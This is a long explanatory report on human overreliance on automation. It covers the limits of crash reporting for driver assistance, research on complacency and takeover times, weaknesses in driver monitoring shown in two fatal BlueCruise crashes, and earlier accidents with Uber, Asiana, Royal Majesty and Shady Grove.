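The reports also don't include how far each manufacturer's customers drive with the system on. The comparison below uses invented figures for two manufacturers.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with automation on | 1 billion km | 20 million km |
| Actual crashes | 500 | 20 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 90% | 15% |
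| Crashes reported | 450 | 3 |
| Reported crashes per million km | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Actual crashes per million km | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose carmaker A files 150 times as many crash reports as carmaker B, and its cars drive 50 times as far. A's cars crash half as often for the distance they drive, but they appear three times as dangerous because their crashes are six times as likely to be reported. The types of road also affect the comparison, because a system that works only on motorways avoids most junctions and pedestrians. And the reports include crashes in which the automation did nothing wrong, such as when another driver hits the car from behind.

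None of this shows that Tesla's system is safe. The distances driven and the number of missing crashes could count for or against it, and the public data aren't enough to tell which. Partial automation is also common in other makes. A study of manufacturers that account for 80 per cent of the US passenger fleet, excluding Tesla, found lane centring in 54 per cent of 2023 models. The NTSB therefore thinks that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported, and recommends that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash it must report. In 2017 the NTSB also asked, without success, for reports of the distance driven with automation on. At present, a manufacturer that detects more of its crashes has to report more, which makes its record look worse.

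The reports are still useful for finding patterns to investigate. According to MPR News (2025), they helped regulators build the case for Tesla's Autopilot recall in late 2023. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who studied the data, said she saw "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". Tesla's better crash detection may partly explain why its cars predominate. But investigators can examine how each crash happened, and repeated driver inattention can be evidence of a defect even if the crash rate is unknown.

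### What the public may see

NHTSA publishes much of the data it receives, but manufacturers can ask it to withhold confidential business information. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had the crash description removed from 99.9 per cent of its reports. Almost all of Tesla's reports also lack the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

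Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software works, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The concern is real, since a rival could see which update reduced crashes without paying for the testing. In the audit of its late reports, Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential because they would reveal how its cars operate and transmit data. The regulator still has the full report when details are redacted for the public, so it can investigate defects. Publishing everything could lead to unfair comparisons, especially when the counts are this skewed, and a detailed description might identify a victim.

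US courts have accepted much of the commercial argument. In September 2025 a judge let NHTSA withhold other material supplied by Tesla as confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). *The Washington Post*, which sued separately for the crash reports, argued that drivers can already see their car's software version, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge in that case ruled that the software versions and crash descriptions were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-area field would cause harm.

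In two fatal crashes in October 2025, Tesla cars had stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona, other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says that Tesla's reports confirm driver assistance was engaged, but that the descriptions are blacked out. Readers can't tell whether the software stopped the cars, the drivers did, or something broke. If the software was responsible, other owners would want to know whether their cars have the same version.

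Police may lack this information too. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central strip of a New Jersey motorway and killed an oncoming driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". But the reporting order covers any use within 30 seconds of a crash, so that entry alone doesn't show that the software was steering when the car left its lane. At 110 km/h a car travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds, so the driver could have taken over well before then. The description that Tesla redacted might show whether the software was still steering.

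The case for secrecy is strongest for software versions, because competitors could use them to follow a product's progress. It is weakest for the operating area, which Tesla's customers need to know to use the system safely. Crash descriptions fall in between. NHTSA could remove technical details and victims' identities from them but keep who was steering, what the car did and whether it gave a warning. It could also replace each software version number with a code and release the key after a year or two. Researchers could then at least see whether similar crashes involved the same software, although the codes would still give competitors some of the information Tesla wants to protect.

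## Why people stop checking automation

Crash records can show that a driver did not brake, as in the two BlueCruise crashes, but they rarely show why. One common reason is that people stop watching automation closely after supervising it for long enough while it works. Psychologists were already studying this decades before vehicles used machine learning, so most of the theory and many of the experiments concern conventional automation.

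### What the terms mean

Overreliance is a behaviour, whatever people feel about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting a wrong output or handing over a task that the system should not have. The paper is about language models, but the definition also applies to vehicles. Several narrower terms describe related problems. The examples in the table all involve a ship's officer whose bridge has an AI lookout.

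| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checking too seldom because the automation has worked well | The officer looks at the radar once an hour instead of every few minutes |
| Automation bias, omission | Missing something because the automation did not flag it | The officer does not turn for a buoy that the lookout failed to report |
| Automation bias, commission | Following wrong advice despite evidence against it | The officer turns away from a reported vessel although the sea ahead is clearly empty |
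| Mode confusion | Being wrong about what the automation is currently doing | The officer thinks the autopilot is avoiding traffic, but it is only holding a heading |
| Loss of skill | Becoming worse at a task through lack of practice | The officer can no longer judge by eye whether two ships will collide |

Complacency often leads to errors of omission, because an officer who seldom checks the automation relies on its alerts and may miss a problem that triggers no alert. Mode confusion can affect even an officer who is watching carefully, but a clearer display may fix it. A clearer display won't restore lost skills, and the loss may go unnoticed until the officer has to take over.

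### Four explanations

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the job of monitoring automation is itself at fault. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A computer also weighs more factors than an operator can, and does so faster, so the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier research, mostly on industrial plants, and ran no experiment of her own.

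Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse". They argue that designers and managers can promote both through "abuse", in which designers automate functions, and managers introduce them, without enough regard for the effect on the people who operate them.

Advertising has a similar effect if it leads people to expect too much of a driver assistance system. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists. Two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what these systems can do, and 30 per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of them as the leading cause of safety problems. The survey measures opinion, and the brake manufacturer Brembo paid for it.

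In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do, and it has good resolution if it rises and falls with the automation's capability. A driver who trusts lane centring equally in sunshine and heavy rain may have about the right level of trust on average, but that trust has poor resolution.

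Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated task to the others. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not stop it. A flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supports this account. Volunteers who also had manual tasks were poor at noticing failures in an automated engine monitor, especially if its reliability had been constant. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed failures very well. Boredom alone would not explain that difference, although the sessions may have been too short for vigilance to fall far.

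These explanations point to different remedies. If Lee and See are right, better information about a system's limits should lead people to check at the right moments. Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that taking away the driver's phone would help more than better information. Bainbridge would expect neither measure to keep someone alert through hours when nothing happens, so she recommended alarms and regular manual operation.

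*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes an anecdote that counts against relying on information alone to keep drivers attentive. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He knew this was not a recommended use. He presumably understood the system better than most customers do, but that understanding did not keep his attention on the road.

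### How checking declines

Suppose a driver meets one hazard a day that the automation has to handle, and the automation misses one in 1,000. The driver will experience a miss about once every 2.7 years. If engineers cut the miss rate to one in 10,000, the interval grows to about 27 years.

Drivers who check the automation nearly always find nothing wrong, and skipping a check usually has no consequences. If the automation misses one hazard every 1,000 days and a driver looks away during half of all hazards, he will be looking away during a miss only once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years. Until then, his experience gives him reason to believe he is checking enough. Meanwhile, there is something new on his phone every few minutes, and reading it is immediately rewarding in a way that watching an empty road is not.

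Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can. An autopilot, for example, might hold the wings level against an increasing fuel imbalance. The pilots see a steady aircraft until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, and then they have to take over an aircraft already starting to roll. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

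Forcing people to check automation is hard. Plant managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help more, but someone still has to notice if an alarm stops working.

The result of all this is that better automation may bring less safety than its test scores suggest. If the automation misses a share *m* of hazards and the person catches a share *c* of those misses, the share that gets through is

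m × (1 − c).

| Automation misses | Person catches | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% of misses | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% of misses | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% of misses | 1 in 100,000 |

In the second row, the automation is ten times better, but just as many hazards get through as before because the person has stopped checking. If the automation had improved only fivefold, one hazard in 5,000 would get through, twice as many as before. In the third row, the person still catches half the misses, so fewer hazards get through than at the start. Whether better automation reduces the number of hazards that get through therefore depends on how much the person's attention falls in response, which a test of the automation alone can't measure. The formula also uses an average value for *c*, but in fog, when the automation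 is likely to miss more, the person may catch almost nothing.

Teaching material from NASA describes a similar trade-off, in which more automation helps more when it works and causes bigger problems when it fails. The material recommends making automation more transparent so that the people supervising it can keep track of the situation.

### When checking less makes sense

Nobody can check everything, and people who check reliable systems less often may be using their time well. Suppose a dispatcher needs two minutes to check a bus diversion that an AI has suggested. One suggestion in 500 is wrong, and a wrong one causes three hours of delay. Each check then prevents an average of 180 / 500 = 0.36 minutes of delay, which is less than the time it takes, so skipping it is sensible. The check would be well worth two minutes if a wrong suggestion could send a double-decker under a low bridge.

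Checking can also do harm if the person is bad at telling good advice from bad. For example, an AI might give wrong advice 1 per cent of the time. If a supervisor catches half of these errors but also replaces 2 per cent of the good suggestions with bad ones, the overall error rate rises to about 2.5 per cent, so accepting all the advice would have been safer.

These examples make it difficult to say when someone is complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people check automation with the best pattern of checking, using a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constantly reliable automation checked less efficiently, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The result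 depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and not looking, but it does show that researchers need a standard for good checking before they call anyone complacent.

The case for checking less is weak for a driver, because a glance at the road takes little effort and a missed hazard can kill, often someone outside the car who had no part in the decision. Drivers also judge reliability from their own trips, which may have included few of the conditions in which the system fails. A driver with good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, would relax a little on a clear motorway and watch closely at roadworks.

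### How long drivers take to respond

A driver who has looked away needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a warning or a critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average over 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds. At 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s, or about 120 km/h), a car covers

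33.4 × 2.7 ≈ 90 metres

in that time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 139 metres to stop, for a total of about 230 metres. Drivers with a phone or other device in their hands took an average of 1.33 seconds longer, which adds 44 metres. Reading or watching something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds.

The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experiments had different requirements. The longest came from a study with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. In general, drivers with more time took 1.35 seconds longer to respond. The 2.72-second figure therefore reflects both how fast people can take over and how fast they thought they needed to.

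An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions are outliers and that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean. They add that the review measured how soon drivers took over, not how well. By that measure, a driver who takes the wheel after two seconds but swerves into the next lane is still counted as quick.

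The biggest limitation for studying overreliance is that 486 of the 520 results come from experiments in which the car asked the driver to take over. Automation that overlooks a stationary lorry makes no such request, because it has not detected a problem. Studies that compared the two situations found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a request. Even without a request, people in an experiment are probably more prepared than drivers on an ordinary commute.

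Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The realism of the simulator made little difference to the average takeover time, which was 2.67 seconds with the simplest equipment and 2.57 in the most realistic group, which included the real cars. But no simulator session reproduces months of uneventful driving. Participants were a full second faster the second time they took over than the first, and a driver on the road may never have had to take over before. This suggests that takeovers are slower on the road than in simulators. However, a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so some participants may respond with less urgency than they would in traffic. Zhang and colleagues could not examine drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, because many studies did not report them.

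### What drivers do after a month

Field studies take place in real traffic and last longer, but their samples are small. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Cameras recorded their eyes and hands around each of 3,858 attention alerts. Autopilot began with a visual reminder. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

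| Alerts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder only | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated alerts | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

The drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its reminders. They avoided escalation by answering the first reminder sooner, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. In the periods around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Sixteen alerts ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

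The alert counts are an imperfect measure of attention. At the time, Autopilot used the force on the steering wheel to gauge attention, so a driver with a light grip could trigger a reminder while watching the road. In 52 per cent of first reminders where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Glance data are better evidence, but about a third of the data for first reminders are missing because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems.

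In a separate four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 29 people in three groups drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in the last two weeks, they were more likely to do something distracting with their eyes and hands, or to let go of the wheel, when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove manually. Two groups became less attentive over the month. The third was inattentive from the start, and was distracted for more than 30 per cent of its time with Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different software versions, but the researchers could not say whether this caused the difference.

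IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports a similar change in an earlier study of Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they may choose quiet roads where they would be more distracted anyway. They also knew that researchers were collecting data, which probably made them behave better than usual. Attention fell in all the studies, but the studies were far too small to show how many crashes result. The results suggest that *c* in the earlier formula declines within weeks, but they don't establish its value.

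### Loss of skill

Drivers who look up in time still have to respond correctly. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. The unpractised operator then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average when they have had the least practice.

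Operators' knowledge also fades, as does their sense of what is going on. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds doesn't have time to do that.

An experiment with airline pilots suggests that physical skills last better than mental ones when automation takes over. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly still good, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate too. But all these pilots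 had learned to fly by hand first, so the experiment can't settle Bainbridge's worry that the first people to supervise automation were relying on skills their successors would never acquire.

Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. People may perform worse than the automation while they are in control. A simulator avoids that danger but can only include faults that somebody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get so little practice at work.

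### AI advice to controllers, pilots and crews

Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice act more slowly and less smoothly than those who work out the actions themselves. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented case in which an AI recommends a new landing order after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly at an airport. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the invented case, the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation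 in the time available. If this keeps happening, she may start ignoring the AI, including its good advice, or accepting its recommendations without understanding them. One possible cause is that small changes in the data keep altering the recommended order, so a steadier output might prevent both reactions.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring how often operators accept advice. The acceptance rate alone would not reveal overreliance, because a controller who accepts 99 per cent of suggestions may be right to do so if 99 per cent are good. It would be better to measure how often she rejects bad ones. Trainers could plant known errors in simulator exercises, but probably not in live traffic, because Bainbridge warns that artificial failures make people distrust the system.

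There are far fewer measurements of how professionals respond to current AI than of how car drivers do. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests AI agents under a regulated assessment framework, with people taking part. Even if an agent scores well, controllers could still follow it too readily when it is wrong. Language models may make this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the models' fluent, confident wording makes errors hard to spot, and that people short of time may accept an answer without checking it. Most of their examples come from fields such as medicine, law and programming.

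The driving results may not apply directly to jobs with different workloads. A busy controller has many tasks competing for attention, so Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation seems the most relevant. An officer on a night watch in the open ocean, or a train driver supervising automatic operation on a quiet line, may have almost nothing to do for hours, which is closer to the situation Bainbridge described. Removing distractions might help the controller but leave the officer and the train driver with even less to keep them alert.

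## Overreliance in crashes and groundings, and the monitoring meant to prevent it

Driving on a quiet motorway at night with automation on can be nearly as uneventful as a night watch at sea. The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 happened in those conditions, eight days apart. Both cars had a driver monitoring system (DMS), which uses a camera and software to assess whether the driver is paying attention. In both crashes, the system classed the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before impact.

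### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9.48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit is 70 mph. Its driver was using BlueCruise hands-free and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and according to the NTSB the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without slowing down and killed the Honda's driver.

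In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." A driver who expects an empty road sees little in such short glances. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time.

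BlueCruise's cruise control was not designed to brake for the Honda either. Above 65 mph, it ignores any vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving, because they can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at such a speed.

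The Philadelphia crash happened at 3.16 a.m. on 3 March, in roadworks on Interstate 95. A Hyundai driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. A 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise hands-free hit the Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both men died. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. An image from her car's cabin camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone.

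Because the road curved, she could have seen the Hyundai for at most about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight if she had been driving at the speed limit. The car's combined camera and radar system registered the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise, and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to properly link its speed-limit assistant to BlueCruise as contributing factors.

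The evidence for overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, had driven the car nearly 12,000 miles and understood the system. The NTSB could not interview the Philadelphia driver. She may have relied on BlueCruise too much, but alcohol alone could explain much of what she did, since drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without any automation.

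### How both drivers passed as attentive

Ford's camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar touch signal, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop. But a 0.2-second look at the road resets the five-second timer.

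The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. He spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds not watching the road. His short glances at the road kept resetting the timer after the second alert, and the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

In Philadelphia, the problem was the camera's position. It faces the driver from behind the steering wheel, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators put a volunteer in the same model of car, matched his posture to the driver's, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software recorded him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked just below the windscreen without the phone, it correctly recorded that he was not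 watching the road.

Stricter designs exist. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, sets criteria for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Ignored | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
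| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Can pass as watching the road | The system must detect it |

Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4. Ford's timer never gets past 1.6 seconds, so the driver receives no alert. Under Euro NCAP's criteria, the total time looking away reaches ten seconds after 12.4 seconds of driving. At San Antonio speeds, the car will have travelled more than 400 metres by then, so the stricter rule also leaves a long stretch in which the driver could miss something.

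### The settings Ford allowed

A driver could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. Neither driver had done this, but the NTSB objected to a design that lets people turn off a safeguard just when they are likely to be paying less attention.

Ford's speed-limit assistant, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, reads road signs and map data and adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Ford in Philadelphia was going 27 mph over, so the NTSB inferred that the assistant was off. Even if the assistant had been on, its most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. Hands-free BlueCruise worked up to 80 mph, and the version that requires a hand on the wheel worked up to 113 mph (182 km/h).

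BlueCruise's hands-free driving stayed on through roadworks unless the lanes were closed or narrowed too much. The lanes in Philadelphia were a foot narrower than usual, which was within the system's limits, and it did not slow the car or prompt the driver to pay more attention.

Letting drivers choose their speed leaves responsibility with the person legally in charge. It also assumes that they know how badly emergency braking performs at night, at high speed, against a stationary car, which few could have worked out from the manual.

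The NTSB credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and with monitoring drivers by camera, since some earlier systems sensed only force on the steering wheel. It asked Ford to make emergency braking compulsory with BlueCruise in new vehicles, set tighter speed margins, and fix the two weaknesses in driver monitoring.

In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The company called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. In the San Antonio crash, however, the driver who had been drinking was the man in the Honda. His drinking might explain why he had stopped, but not why the Ford failed to stop. In Shepardson's account of the statement, Ford describes the Mach-E driver as impaired in only one of the two crashes.

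Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about what Ford had designed the system to do. According to CBT News, the board concluded that the crashes would still have occurred with an updated BlueCruise. CBT News also reported that NHTSA had three investigations into the system pending.

### A paid operator in Tempe

Operators who are trained and paid to monitor an automated system can still stop paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. The car was running a developmental automated driving system, and its operator was supposed to watch the road and step in when needed. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before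 the impact.

The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action to reduce false alarms. The car travelled about 17 metres during that second. By then it was too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed the system only to sound a warning and slow gently when a collision was unavoidable. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its test system was driving.

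Uber's engineers limited the car's automatic braking because they relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the operator behaved as though the car would handle them. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed the cabin video that would have shown what operators were doing. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision and inadequate safety assessment as contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

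### The same pattern in older automation

The four accidents below involved conventional automation, not machine learning. In each, people misunderstood what the automation was doing, though not all of them trusted it too much.

On 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, wrongly believed that the autothrottle was maintaining their speed as they approached San Francisco. They had been too high, and the pilot flying had selected a mode that he expected to help them descend. The aircraft instead began to climb towards a higher altitude set earlier, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to "hold", which leaves the levers where they are. The display in front of the pilots showed "hold". The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, before the aircraft hit a sea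 wall. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it.

**At sea.** In June 1995, officers on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, thought the autopilot was following a course based on satellite positions. But the antenna cable had come loose soon after departure, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, so the autopilot could not correct for wind and current. A small "DR" on the receiver's display showed the change. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt.

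The officers had plotted their position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. They would have found the error if they had compared that position with the one from another radio navigation system on the bridge. An officer also mistook a radar echo for a buoy he was expecting, because it appeared about where the buoy should have been according to the faulty position. The NTSB cited overreliance on the automated bridge equipment, poor training and deficient design.

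On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* struck a reef off Samoa because the crew did not realise that the autopilot was still on and holding the ship's course, according to the navy's Court of Inquiry. When the ship did not respond to their attempts to turn it, they believed that the thruster controls had failed. The ship caught fire and sank the next day, after all 75 people on board had escaped. This was mode confusion more than overreliance, since the crew were watching and trying to act. The inquiry also found faults in training, planning and supervision.

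Managers relied too much on automation at Shady Grove station, near Washington. In January 1996, a metro train under automatic control slid past the platform on icy rails and hit a parked train, killing its driver. Two months earlier, managers had banned routine manual driving, even in bad weather, believing that automatic operation would stop trains safely in all conditions. Even a driver who noticed a problem would therefore have needed permission to act on it. The system's braking pattern required more grip than the icy rails provided. The NTSB criticised management for adopting automatic operation in all weather without understanding its limits, and for not letting staff use their own judgement.

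### Which remedies fit which failure

A camera checks a driver's attention better than a steering-wheel sensor does. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the journey that ended in the first fatal US crash with partial automation, at Williston, Florida, in 2016. In that time it detected the driver's hands, through steering force, for a total of 25 seconds. But a camera records only where the eyes point, and a daydreaming driver can face forward for minutes.

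Drivers respond quickly to alerts, but the effect may not last. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-on mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, which he did within two seconds each time. In the last half-minute before the crash, he looked up after each eyes-off-road alert and then went back to the screen. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to respond to the first reminder without paying more attention overall. A quick glance is less likely to satisfy a system that counts repeated lapses, as Euro NCAP's criteria require.

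Locking drivers out of the automation has the same weakness if only ignored alerts count towards a lockout. The San Antonio driver answered every alert, so such a rule would not have caught the problem. Manufacturers could instead lock drivers out after several alerts in a short time, but they would then need to reduce false alerts to avoid locking out people who were watching the road.

None of this monitoring detects a drunk driver. Ford built its DMS to find distraction, not impairment or drowsiness. Its separate drowsiness warning analyses how the driver steers, so it works only when the driver is steering. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks some people buy these systems to get home drunk (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*). Congress told the US Department of Transportation to issue a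 rule by November 2024 requiring impairment detection in new cars. NHTSA missed that deadline and had set no date for a final rule when the NTSB reported in March 2026.

Shared control instead gives the driver something to do. The car lets the driver adjust the steering easily and keeps less exactly to the middle of the lane, so drivers can feel that their input is needed. Research cited by the NTSB found that this improves engagement. But it works only with hands on the wheel, and carmakers have been moving away from requiring that. In another study the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Smoother automation is more pleasant to use, so shared control is hard to sell.

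In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy cites a 2001 air traffic control study that supports the idea. Controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored traffic than when they directed it, and the difference was larger in heavy traffic. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but leaves lane centring off because she knows she would get distracted.

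Manual practice helps people who notice a problem and must then handle it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew noticed the disconnection but never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Asiana also gave its pilots little encouragement to fly manually. Practice would have made little difference in the Ford crashes, however, because neither driver tried to steer or brake.

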